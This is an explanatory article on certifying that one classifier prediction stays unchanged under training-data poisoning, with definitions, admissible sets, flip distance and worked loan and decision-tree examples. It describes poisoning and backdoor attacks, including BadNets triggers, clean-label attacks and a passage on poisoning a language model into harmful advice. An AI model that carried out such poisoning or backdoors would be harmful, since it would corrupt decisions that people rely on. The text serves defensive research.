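# Robustness of a single prediction to data poisoning

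## Training data, poisoning and the question about one prediction

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning system's training data. A single prediction is robust to data poisoning if the system would have given the same answer to the same input after any alteration from a stated list. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and program verification have studied this property since about 2019, mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories.

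### Learning from past applications

A bank that wants to automate its loan decisions might hold records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, existing debts, years in the current job and the sum requested, along with how the loan ended, "repaid" or "defaulted". The first four facts are the *input* and the outcome is the *label*. An input together with its label is a training *example*, and the 10,000 examples make up the *training set*.

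A *learner* is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a *classifier*, a rule that gives a label to any input. The bank runs the learner once and then uses the classifier on every new application. It lends if the label is "repaid" and refuses if the label is "defaulted". The label for a new application is a *prediction*. The classifier's *accuracy* is the share of its predictions that are correct, which the bank estimates on past cases that it kept out of training.

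A very simple learner is enough to show the problem. For each new application, its classifier finds the five most similar applications in the training set and predicts their majority label. The similarity measure and the number five are both part of the learner. If the bank changes either, it has a different learner, and the same records may lead to a different prediction.

Suppose an applicant's five nearest records show three defaults and two repaid loans, so the bank refuses her. Suppose also that one of the three defaults is a false entry and the borrower in fact repaid. With the correct label, the vote would be three to two for repayment and she would get the loan, so one entry out of 10,000 decided her case. A second applicant has five defaults among his five nearest records. The bank refuses him too, but three of those labels would have to change to reverse his vote. The same learner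 used the same records to refuse both applicants, and neither can tell from the refusal alone how much it depended on a few entries.

### Poisoning and what the attacker wants

The false entry could be a clerk's mistake, but in data poisoning an attacker puts it in the training data on purpose so that the learner produces a bad classifier. The better-known *adversarial examples* are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a classifier that is already trained.

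Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker can feed false examples to a system trained on user data simply by opening a user account. However, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over the training process, though it lists a few documented cases. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users had poisoned it for less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware until the service misclassified that family. The operators of all three systems kept updating them on whatever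 data came in.

Researchers usually classify poisoning attacks by their aim, and NIST and a 2025 survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use similar categories. Some attacks aim to make the classifier less accurate overall, which NIST calls *availability poisoning* and others call untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail as well. Steinhardt and colleagues raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the defender was filtering out outliers. The operator has a good chance of noticing such an attack because the damage appears in the ordinary performance figures.

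*Targeted poisoning* aims only to change the prediction on one chosen input, or a handful of them. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves his loan. An attacker who controls labels can simply insert several examples that resemble the target and have the label he wants. Researchers have therefore spent more effort on *clean-label* attacks, where the attacker alters training inputs, often too slightly for a person to see, and every label stays correct.

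The number of changes can be very small. In a data set of thousands of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a "0" for which changing two labels was enough that a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold) could fit the training data and call the digit a "4". They assumed the attacker does not know the victim's training procedure, so the result is that some linear classifier would make this mistake, though a particular learner might not choose that classifier.

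In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later adds it to any input whose prediction he wants to control. The first such attack, BadNets in 2017, put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. At the bank, a dishonest broker might plant records in which every loan for a sum ending in 37 was repaid, and then tell his clients to ask for such sums. The classifier works as before on applications without the trigger, so the bank sees nothing wrong.

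### Why defenders wanted proofs

A natural defence is *data sanitization*, in which the defender discards training examples that look anomalous and trains on the rest. This works against many published attacks, which for a while could be mistaken for evidence that it works in general.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker knows about the filter. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the five filters in their study, but their own attacks did. One filter removes any example far from its nearest neighbours, so they placed the poisoned examples in tight clusters, where each was close to other poisoned examples. Other filters remove examples too far from the centre of their class. For those, they wrote the filter's rule into the attack as a constraint and searched for the most damaging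 examples that would still pass. With 3% poisoned data, test error on a collection of spam and ordinary email rose from 3% to 24%. A defender who had tested the filters only against the older attacks would have thought them sound. The study covered only attacks on the overall accuracy of linear classifiers, but this lesson about testing seems to carry over to other aims and other learners.

An attack that changes a prediction proves that the prediction was not robust, but however many attacks fail, another may still succeed. Steinhardt and colleagues noted in 2017 that the space of possible attacks is almost unlimited, so a defence that works against a known set of attacks may fail against a new one. This is true even when the known attacks look weak. Their success depends heavily on the test settings, as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*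 (2022) acknowledges, but they still work in many settings, and someone may build stronger attacks that adapt to the defence.

A proof avoids guessing about future attacks because it covers every training set in a stated collection. If it shows that no change to two labels can alter a prediction, then an attacker's skill in choosing the two labels does not matter. The proof also covers two labels that a clerk got wrong by accident. However, somebody has to specify which changes the proof covers, and it gives no protection against any others.

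### One decision or the average

Some proofs about poisoning are of little use to the applicant. Suppose the bank has a proof that, whatever an attacker does within certain limits, its classifier will get at most 5% of decisions wrong. Over 10,000 new applications, that allows 500 wrong decisions, which could be about any of the applicants. An attacker who cares about one application can therefore target it without violating the guarantee. If he succeeds, the classifier's measured accuracy changes by a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little for anyone to notice.

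Average success rates for attacks also hide differences between individual cases. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image classifier put each of 100 test pictures of aeroplanes into each of the nine other classes. They used a clean-label attack with a budget of 1% of the training set and ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of the runs.

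Xu and colleagues also found that a defender can partly predict which pictures are vulnerable without running any attack. Pictures that an unpoisoned model classified correctly throughout training were harder to poison. The average success rate against them fell as low as 47.28% for certain target classes, compared with 93.83% for pictures that were difficult for the model. This helps a defender decide which pictures to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that a prediction is safe, because even the lowest of these rates is almost half.

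*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses loans and parole to argue for a guarantee for each individual rather than only for the population. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, describes the purpose as making sure that nobody could have tampered with the training data to force a particular outcome. The bank has a stake in this as well as the applicant, because when it approves a loan, it wants to know that the borrower did not get the approval by tampering with the data.

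Gupta and colleagues also suggest that someone the classifier has turned down could contest the decision by asking for the smallest set of training labels that might have tipped the outcome, checking them, and objecting if one is false. The first applicant in the loan case would need to check only the three defaults among her neighbours to find the one that led to her rejection.

### How the question arose

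The first guarantees concerned overall performance. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) traces them to theoretical work from 1995 and 2002 on when learning remains possible with corrupted examples. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues gave approximate upper bounds on the average loss that any attack could cause when the defender removes outliers before training.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can shift the probabilities of a randomized learner's possible results. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that it also limits what an attacker can achieve with a fixed number of changes to the training data, including when the attacker wants a particular label on chosen inputs. But this limit applies to the attacker's expected success over the learner's random choices, so it does not guarantee that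 a given prediction will stay the same.

The question in its present form dates from the end of 2019. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) asked whether the predicted label of a given input would stay the same across a family of training sets, and built a tool called Antidote that can often prove that it would. A few months later, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave each prediction of a linear classifier a guarantee that it would not change if up to a certain number of training labels were changed. They called such guarantees *pointwise*. By June 2020, Levine and Feizi had a pointwise guarantee that also covers inserting and deleting whole examples and works with deep neural networks. They mention other groups working on related guarantees at about the same time.

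Drews and colleagues knew of no earlier technique that could formally verify a learner's robustness to changes in its training set, and Rosenfeld and colleagues called theirs the first pointwise certified defence against any type of poisoning. These claims to be first can probably both be true, because Drews and colleagues proved properties of a standard kind of learner's predictions without changing the learner, while Rosenfeld and colleagues designed a new learner whose predictions come with proofs. Levine and Feizi also designed a learner of this second kind.

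For the five-neighbour bank, robustness can be proved by counting. If up to two labels in the records may be false, the second applicant's refusal is secure because reversing it would take three changed labels, whereas a single one could reverse the first applicant's. With a more complicated learner, checking five records is not enough, and there are usually far too many possible training sets to retrain on each. In both cases, the applicant wants to know whether this learner would have given the application the same label if the bank's records had differed in any of the ways there is reason to fear.

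## The definition, part by part

The definition needs symbols for four things. L is the learner, T is the training set it starts from, and x is the input. L(T) is then the classifier that the learner makes out of T, and L(T)(x) is the label that this classifier gives to x. The *admissible set*, Δ(T), is the stated collection of training sets against which the prediction has to hold. In the definition of Drews and colleagues, x is robust to poisoning T if

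L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

In the bank example, T is the 10,000 loan records, L is the five-neighbour rule and x is an application. Δ(T) might contain every version of the records in which at most two labels differ from the bank's own. Of the two applicants' refusals, only the second then satisfies the condition.

The definition does not refer to the correct label for x, so a robust prediction can be wrong. The definition assumes a deterministic learner, one that always makes the same classifier from the same training set. Learners that use random numbers need extra care.

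### Thirteen points on a line

Drews and colleagues illustrate the definition with a training set of thirteen numbers, of which 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white and 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The learner builds a *decision tree* of depth one, which splits the numbers into those at most c and those greater than c, for some whole number c. For a new input, the tree predicts the majority colour of the training points on the same side of the split.

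The learner picks the c that leaves the two groups least mixed. A group with w white and b black points scores 2wb/(w + b), which is its size multiplied by its Gini impurity, a standard measure of diversity. A group of one colour scores zero. Cutting at 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right, for a total of 28/9, about 3.1. Cutting at 11 moves a third black point to the left and raises the total to 4.2, and every other cut scores even higher. So the tree cuts at 10 and labels input 5 white, because it falls on the left, where most points are white.

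Suppose an attacker may have contributed up to two of the thirteen points, and nobody knows which. Drews and colleagues count every training set left after removing at most two points as admissible. There are 78 ways to remove two points, 13 ways to remove one and 1 way to remove none, which makes 92 training sets. If the attacker added no more than two points, the clean training set is one of the 92.

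For the prediction to be robust, all 92 trees must label input 5 white. The trees can differ, and the white majority around 5 can be larger in some than in others. The condition holds here. Whichever two points are removed, the best cut still falls between the last remaining white point and the first black point after it, which leaves 5 on the left with at least five white points and at most two black ones.

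One could check this by training 92 trees, but with 1,000 points and up to ten removals there would be about 10²³ of them.

The prediction for input 5 also survives any three removals, since its side of the cut still has at least four white points and at most two black. Removing the four points 7, 8, 9 and 10 changes it. The remaining points are 0 (black), 1 to 3 (white), 4 (black) and 11 to 14 (black), and the best cut moves to 3, with a score of 1.5 against 2.4 for a cut at 10. Input 5 then falls on the right, where all five points are black, so its label becomes black. The *flip distance* of a prediction is the smallest budget at which some admissible training set changes it. For input 5 under removals, it is 4.

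### Changing one argument at a time

The verdict "robust" depends on x, L, T and Δ, and the same thirteen points show that changing any one of them can reverse it. The examples need a rule for ties, so suppose that when several cuts are equally good the learner takes the smallest c. (The results for input 5 above hold however the learner breaks ties.)

Robustness depends on the input. With the full training set, inputs 5 and 10 are both classified as white, but the prediction for 5 withstands three removals, while a single removal can change the prediction for 10. If training point 10 is removed, cuts at 9 and 10 divide the remaining points identically, and the learner chooses 9. Input 10 then falls to the right of the cut and is classified as black.

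A one-nearest-neighbour learner labels input 5 black, because the closest training point, 4, is black. Without point 4, the closest points are 3 and 7, both white, so removing one point flips the prediction. With the same training set and input, flipping the tree's prediction took four removals.

Next, suppose the training set had never contained 7, 8 and 9. The tree would still cut at 10 and label input 5 white, but removing point 10 alone would change the label to black. The flip distance would therefore drop from 4 to 1. It could not drop further, because flipping the prediction takes at least four removals from the original set, and only three points are missing. In general, m removals that leave the prediction unchanged reduce the flip distance by at most m.

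The last argument is the admissible set, and both the number and the kind of changes it allows matter. With a budget of four removals instead of two, input 5 is no longer robust. Three removals can't flip the prediction for input 5, but three label changes can. If the labels of points 7, 8 and 9 change to black, the best cut moves to 3 and input 5 falls on the side with eight black points and one white.

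The trained classifier is not one of the four arguments. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines risk and robustness for a learner rather than a classifier, because a learner that receives different data will usually return a different classifier. Suppose a second learner ignores its data and always returns the rule "white up to 10, black above". On the thirteen points, it produces the same tree as the first learner. Yet no poisoning can change its predictions, while four removals can change the first learner's label for input 5. Since the two trees are identical, an auditor who receives only a trained model cannot determine whether its predictions are robust in this sense.

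### Other ways to say the same thing

A prediction is robust exactly when no counterexample exists, meaning no T' in Δ(T) for which L(T')(x) differs from L(T)(x).

Equivalently, the prediction is robust if the set of reachable labels for x, {L(T')(x) : T' in Δ(T)}, has a single member. This equivalence requires T itself to be in Δ(T). Otherwise, training on any set in Δ(T) might produce the label black while training on T produced white. Drews and colleagues avoid this problem by including T. In one of their examples, Δ(T) consists of T and every subset of T with exactly ten fewer points.

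Most papers use a family of admissible sets Δₙ(T), where the budget n is the largest number of changes allowed. Raising the budget adds members to the set and removes none, so a prediction with a counterexample at one budget has one at every larger budget. A prediction is therefore robust at budget n exactly when n is below the flip distance. If no budget produces a counterexample, the flip distance is infinite, as with the learner that ignores its data.

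A robust prediction also stays robust when the admissible set shrinks. If x is robust for Δ(T) and Γ(T) is contained in Δ(T), then every T' in Γ(T) is also in Δ(T), so L(T')(x) = L(T)(x), and x is robust for Γ(T) too. A certificate against two removals therefore covers one removal, and it covers any attacker with further restrictions, such as one who can only have added white points. Someone who cannot describe the attacker's options exactly can also work with a larger collection that is easier to describe. But the larger collection may contain a counterexample that the attacker could never have produced.

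### Two numbers for one prediction

Some papers report a prediction's robustness as its flip distance, and others as the largest number of changes the prediction withstands, which is one less. For input 5 under removals, these numbers are 4 and 3.

Gupta and colleagues use the smallest number of label changes that produces the attacker's label, and note that other authors prefer that number minus one. Their number is also defined for linear classifiers as a family, not for one learner. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines a "radius" that is also the smallest budget at which the output changes. By contrast, the main theorem of Levine and Feizi gives a number of insertions and deletions, and the label stays the same up to and including that number.

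Gao and colleagues mix the two in a single definition. They interpret a prediction's number b to mean that an attack with budget b will not change the label, but their formal condition is that changing the label takes a budget of at least b. For input 5, b can be at most 3 under the first reading and at most 4 under the second. This difference of one hardly matters when a certificate covers hundreds of changes, but some certificates cover only a handful, and for those it can make a comparison between two methods unfair.

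Gao and colleagues also define robustness differently, as the smallest budget at which the learner gets x wrong, so a prediction that is already wrong has robustness zero. The flip distance used here is the smallest budget that changes the learner's original prediction, so it can be large even when that prediction is wrong. The two numbers agree whenever the original prediction is correct.

### More than two labels

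With two labels, "the prediction will not change" and "the prediction will not become what the attacker wants" mean the same thing, provided the attacker wants the other label. With three or more, the first can be false while the second is true, because the prediction can change to a label the attacker doesn't want.

Suppose the bank sorts loans into "repaid", "repaid late" and "defaulted", and its learner takes a vote among the seven nearest records. An applicant has four neighbours who repaid and three who repaid late. Changing one label from "repaid" to "repaid late" reverses that vote, so her flip distance under label changes is 1. An attacker who wants her labelled "defaulted" must change three labels. Two changes give "defaulted" only two votes, and one of the other outcomes still has at least three of the remaining five. Three changes can give "defaulted" three votes and leave the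 other outcomes with two each. Her prediction is therefore not robust at a budget of two, even though an attacker with that budget cannot change it to "defaulted".

The flip distance is the smallest of these values over all the other labels. A robust prediction is therefore safe whichever label an attacker targets, whereas a prediction that is safe against one target may still be vulnerable to others. Ghitu and Wicker call the broader property *stability* and the narrower one *validity*. They say that the two largely coincide in classification because there are few possible outputs, but the applicant's case shows that they can differ with only three labels.

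They focus on text generation, where a language model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Poisoning that makes a model begin a cleaning tip with "To" instead of "You" changes the output but harms nobody, while poisoning that makes it recommend mixing bleach with ammonia could get somebody hurt. A proof that rules out only harmful changes may be more useful, and it can hold at poisoning budgets where robustness to every change fails.

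*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers these variants with a *safe set* of outputs that the prediction must stay within. If the set contains only the learner's present answer, the requirement matches the definition of Drews and colleagues. If it contains every label except the attacker's, the requirement is validity. If it contains only the correct label, the share of inputs whose predictions are proved to stay within it is the *certified accuracy*.

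### The classifier can change while the prediction stands

Robustness restricts the classifiers L(T') at one place, the input x. Elsewhere they may do anything.

In the thirteen-point example, removing the black points 11, 12 and 13 changes the tree drastically but leaves input 5 white. Cutting at 0 now puts one black point on the left, and seven white and two black on the right. Cutting at 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left, and one black on the right. Both cuts score 28/9, and the learner breaks the tie by taking the smaller c. The original tree labelled inputs up to 10 white and those above black. The new tree labels inputs up to 0 black and those above white, so every input from 11 upwards or from 0 downwards gets the opposite label.

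This is also typical of larger systems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that poisoning can affect every parameter of a trained model and every later prediction. A proof of robustness for x allows all of these changes as long as the label of x stays the same. This is the right requirement for an applicant who cares about one decision, and it is much weaker than requiring an unchanged classifier. A certificate for one application is therefore no evidence about the next, even if the applicants are very similar. The certificate also doesn't cover the reasons for a decision. If the bank explains a refusal by quoting the tree's question, changing a few training records might have led to the same refusal through a different question.

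### Changes to the input at test time

Research on adversarial examples uses a definition with nearly the same form. That definition fixes the classifier M and requires that M(x') = M(x) for every input x' close enough to x. Data-poisoning robustness instead fixes x and varies the training set, and therefore the classifier. Levine and Feizi describe a test-time certificate as a lower bound on the distance from x to the boundary where the classifier's label changes, and a poisoning certificate as a lower bound on the number of changes to the training data needed to change the label.

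A prediction can be robust to changes in its input without being robust to changes in the training data, and vice versa. If the nearest-neighbour learner has one white point at 0 and one black point at 100, the boundary is at 50, so input 10 can move by almost 40 without changing its label. But removing the single white point turns every input black. If there are instead a thousand white points at 0 and a thousand black points at 100, increasing input 49.9 by 0.2 changes its label, but an attacker who can only remove training points would have to remove all thousand white ones to change it.

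A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input. An application with the trigger is a different input from the same application without it, so a certificate for the clean version does not cover the version with the trigger. *Abstract Gradient Training* therefore requires a backdoor certificate to allow for both changes together.

### Algorithmic stability

An older idea from learning theory looks even closer. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied how much a learner's output changes when one training example is removed. They wanted to bound the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data, and they considered variation from random sampling rather than from an attacker.

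They measure the change in *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the correct answer. A learner has *uniform stability* β if removing any one example from any training set of size m changes the loss on any labelled input by at most β. This is a property of the learner alone, because it must hold for every training set and every input. Their bounds become informative when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

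Uniform stability is too strict when the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that β can then only be 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only if the learner always returns the same function. Requiring that no single removal ever change any label, for any training set and any input, would therefore rule out every learner whose output depends on its data. This is a good argument for asking about one prediction at a time.

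They also discuss a weaker, average form of stability, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee about each prediction. For a learner that votes among the k nearest neighbours, the probability that removing a given example changes the label of a randomly drawn input is at most k/m. With five neighbours and 10,000 records, that bound is one in 2,000. The first loan applicant's prediction can still change. If one of her three defaulting neighbours is removed and the next nearest record shows a repaid loan, her refusal becomes an approval.

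Bousquet and Elisseeff get useful results for classification by studying learners that compute a numerical score and use its sign as the label. One is the support vector machine, here without its usual constant term. It minimizes the average *hinge loss* plus λ times the squared size of the score function. The hinge loss is 1 − ys, or zero if that is negative, where s is the score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. For inputs of length at most κ, they show that removing one of m training examples changes any score by at most κ²/(2λm). With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.005.

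Let a positive score mean "repaid", and consider an applicant who will repay and whose score is 0.002. If a removal takes her score to −0.002, her hinge loss rises from 0.998 to 1.002, which is within the bound, but her label flips from "repaid" to "defaulted". With a penalty a thousand times weaker, the bound is 5, which allows far larger changes. If another applicant's score falls from 3 to 0.1, his loss rises from 0 to 0.9, but his label stays "repaid". So neither a small change in loss nor a stable label implies the other.

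The two ideas can be connected if one also knows how far the score is from zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof still divides the total loss by m after the removal. If retraining follows the same convention, the bounds for successive removals add up, and n removals move any score by at most nκ²/(2λm). A label is then robust at budget n whenever its score is further from zero than that. With the stronger penalty, a label with a score of 0.1 is robust to any 19 removals, because together they can move the score by at most 0.095. For the applicant at 0.002, the same calculation doesn't establish robustness, even at a budget of one.

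## What kinds of change are allowed, and in which direction

The calculation that allowed for 19 removals does not cover 19 added records or 19 false labels. Researchers have defined an admissible set for each of these kinds of change, and for several others. Some assume that T is clean, while others assume that an attacker may already have altered it, and the same set can support a different guarantee in each case.

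### Six common sets

Let r be the number of examples in T that are missing from another training set T', and let a be the number of examples in T' that are missing from T. These two numbers are enough to define most admissible sets in the literature. Gao and colleagues define all the sets below except Symₙ(T), which Levine and Feizi use.

| Admissible set | Changes it allows | Condition on T' |
|---|---|---|
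| Removeₙ(T) | removing up to n examples | a = 0 and r ≤ n |
| Addₙ(T) | adding up to n examples | r = 0 and a ≤ n |
| Flipₙ(T) | changing up to n labels | a = r ≤ n, with the same inputs |
| Replaceₙ(T) | replacing up to n examples with any others | a = r ≤ n |
| AddRemoveₙ(T) | removing up to n examples and adding up to n | r ≤ n and a ≤ n |
| Symₙ(T) | removing and adding up to n examples in total | r + a ≤ n |

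The sum r + a is the size of the symmetric difference between T and T'. *Run-Off Election* (2023) explains that this is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one set into the other.

In the thirteen-point example, Remove₂(T) has 92 members, and so does Flip₂(T), because with only two colours there are as many ways to recolour up to two points as to remove them. T is the only training set in both. Addₙ(T) and Replaceₙ(T) let the attacker choose new inputs freely, so they are infinite whenever an input can be any real number, and no computer could then check a prediction by retraining on every member.

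Changing a label is the same as replacing an example with a relabeled copy, so Flipₙ(T) lies inside Replaceₙ(T), which lies inside AddRemoveₙ(T). Removeₙ(T) and Addₙ(T) both lie inside Symₙ(T). AddRemove₁₀(T) allows ten removals and ten additions, while Sym₁₀(T) allows ten changes in total, so AddRemoveₙ(T) contains Symₙ(T) and lies inside Sym₂ₙ(T). At the same budget n, a certificate for AddRemoveₙ(T) therefore covers every other set in the table.

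Gao and colleagues regard replacement as essentially as powerful as adding and removing, except that it keeps the size of the training set fixed. The fixed size matters, for example, for a learner that predicts "repaid" if the number of records is even and "defaulted" if it is odd. Replacing records never changes its predictions, but deleting a single record changes all of them. Although this learner is unrealistic, it shows that a certificate against replacements does not necessarily hold against deletions.

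### Converting between budgets

Replacing an example or changing its label uses two units of a budget that counts the symmetric difference, because either change removes one labeled example and adds another. A prediction that is robust for Symₙ(T) therefore withstands n/2 replacements or label changes, rounded down.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, against nine insertions or deletions of training images. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a radius of 9 covers four replacements plus one insertion or deletion, but not five replacements.

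This conversion is safe but can underestimate how many replacements a prediction withstands. For example, the loan applicant's five nearest records are all defaults. An attacker can flip the prediction by inserting three "repaid" records identical to his application, which push the three furthest defaults out of the five. Two insertions or deletions can't flip it, so the flip distance in symmetric difference is 3 and the prediction is robust at 2. The conversion therefore guarantees only that the prediction survives one replacement, but it survives two, because each replacement can change at most one of the five votes.

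Counting the votes directly avoids this loss. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the vote in a nearest-neighbour learner provides certificates against modified, added and removed examples, without any change to the learner.

Restricting the kinds of change an attacker can make can also allow a prediction to be certified against many more changes. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label changes, assuming that an attacker could change only labels. Converting the radius of 9 into label changes gives only four. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because the higher one comes from a different learner, which trains on all the images without their labels and so relies on the images being genuine. The figure of 300 no longer applies if an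 attacker can also insert images.

### Small changes and suspect groups

Replacement lets an attacker turn a record into anything, which is often more than a real attacker could do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also defines a bounded model, in which the attacker can alter up to n examples but can move each feature by at most ε. Formally, T' contains an example (x'ᵢ, y'ᵢ) for each (xᵢ, yᵢ) in T, at most n of these pairs differ, and every feature of x'ᵢ is within ε of the same feature of xᵢ. A second limit, ν, applies to the labels. Setting ν to zero gives clean-label attacks, and setting ε to zero gives label flipping.

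The bounded set always lies inside Replaceₙ(T). The two sets are equal if the attacker may change labels and ε is large enough to span the whole range of possible inputs. In the paper's arbitrary model, the attacker replaces examples with new ones whose inputs come from some fixed range, such as all possible pixel values. Every example also keeps its original place in the training order, which matters for learners that depend on order.

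One can instead limit the total change. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) adds up the distances by which an attacker has moved all the training images, so the attacker can use the whole allowance on one image or spread it over thousands. The total allowed can be small. Levine and Feizi point out that for a similar method from 2020, the largest reported certificate on a set of 13,007 handwritten digits was a distance of two pixels, measured across the entire training set.

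Sometimes only certain people's records are suspect. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduces a small language for describing such cases. Its three basic operations are MISS for missing examples, FLIP for wrong labels and FAKE for false examples. A user can restrict each operation to examples that meet a condition, such as "the person is a woman", and can combine several operations with separate budgets. For instance, a user might specify that up to two women's records are missing and up to one record of any kind is fake. The admissible set then contains every dataset that results from adding at most two women's records and then removing at most one record of any kind.

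The main example has nine job candidates with test scores between 0 and 9. A decision tree of depth one splits them at a score of 3. All four candidates below the split were rejected, and four of the five above it were accepted. If at most one of the nine labels is wrong, and it could be any of them, ten training sets are admissible, including the original. If the only possible error is one wrongful rejection of a Black candidate, three training sets are admissible, because only two Black candidates, with scores of 1 and 8, were rejected. In all three, the tree still splits at 3, and the share of acceptances above the split is either 4/5 or 5/5. A new candidate with a score of 7 is therefore accepted whichever set is correct.

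### Looking back and looking forward

Drews and colleagues use the backward reading of the definition, in which T is the training set in hand, as in the thirteen-point example. Removeₙ(T) then contains every training set the attacker could have started from. If a prediction is robust for this set, it is the same as it would have been without the attacker's contribution.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses the forward reading, in which T is the clean data and the admissible set contains every dataset an attacker could produce from it. If a prediction is robust for that set, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

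An attacker who only adds examples makes the training set larger, so the possible clean sets are smaller than the poisoned one. The reverse holds for an attacker who only removes examples. For both attackers, the admissible sets therefore depend on whether the analysis starts from the clean set or the poisoned one.

| What the attacker does | Looking back, T is the data in hand | Looking forward, T is clean |
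|---|---|---|
| adds up to n examples | Removeₙ(T) | Addₙ(T) |
| removes up to n examples | Addₙ(T) | Removeₙ(T) |
| changes up to n labels | Flipₙ(T) | Flipₙ(T) |
| replaces up to n examples | Replaceₙ(T) | Replaceₙ(T) |
| adds and removes up to n in total | Symₙ(T) | Symₙ(T) |

The literature names these changes in two ways, which can be confusing. Meyer and colleagues reason back from data that may be faulty and name each operation after the suspected fault, so FAKE removes examples and MISS adds them. Gao and colleagues name each class after what the attacker does to the data, so their "adding" attack produces the same admissible set as MISS.

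If labels can change in only one direction, that direction must be chosen with the same care. In the hiring example, the suspected fault is a wrongful rejection, so undoing it means changing rejections to acceptances. Testing how discrimination could corrupt fair records would require changing acceptances to rejections.

A nearest-neighbour learner's prediction can survive many deletions but change after a single insertion. Suppose the learner copies the label of the single closest example, and 100 examples of class A lie nearer to x than any example of class B. After any 99 deletions, at least one of those 100 examples remains and is closer than every B, so the label of x is still A. But if no example lies exactly at x, an attacker can change the label to B by inserting one B example there.

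Because x keeps the label A after any deletion of up to 99 training examples, it would still have been labelled A without the contributions of an attacker who supplied up to 99 of the current examples. This guarantee doesn't cover examples added later, even a single one.

Suppose he does add it. Training on the new set gives the prediction B, and deleting the new example changes it back to A. The flip distance under removals is now 1, so no sound method will certify the prediction against one removal. The same reasoning works for any learner. If up to n insertions have changed a prediction, the clean training set is in Removeₙ(T) and gives a different label, so the prediction is not robust at n. An attacker with n insertions therefore can't mislead a user who relies only on predictions certified against n removals. He can still change predictions, but they won't be certified.

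When more than one neighbour votes, checking removals requires looking at a few more records. The quick test in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) takes the K + n nearest examples, removes n that have the winning label, and checks whether that label still wins. With K = 3 and n = 2, if the five nearest examples are all stars, three stars remain and the prediction is safe. The learner in that paper also chooses K from the training data, so removing examples could change K, and the test has to succeed for every K the learner might choose.

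Removal sets are also useful when there is no attacker. *Abstract Gradient Training* applies the same framework to machine unlearning, where people ask a company to delete their data and the model must then behave as if it had never been trained on that data. In the nearest-neighbour case, any 99 people could withdraw their examples without changing the label of x.

### When the attack has already happened

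With the symmetric difference, both readings use the same kind of set, but it still matters which training set is at its centre. Even if a defender knows that a prediction would have been very robust on clean data, she can examine only the data in hand, which an attacker may have changed. His changes could have made the prediction less robust without altering it, though there is a limit to how much they can reduce its robustness.

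Let d(T, T') be the size of the symmetric difference between T and T', which is r + a. This distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from T to T' through a third set S never takes fewer changes than going directly. Let F(T) be the flip distance of the prediction on x when the training set is T.

Suppose an attacker makes b changes that turn T into S, and the label of x stays the same. Now take any training set T' that gives x a different label. Since F(T) is the smallest number of changes to T that can do this,

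F(T) ≤ d(T, T') ≤ d(T, S) + d(S, T') = b + d(S, T').

So d(S, T') is at least F(T) − b. This holds for every T' that gives a different label, so F(S) ≥ F(T) − b. This means that b insertions and deletions that don't change the prediction lower its flip distance by at most b. The same limit held for removals in the thirteen-point example.

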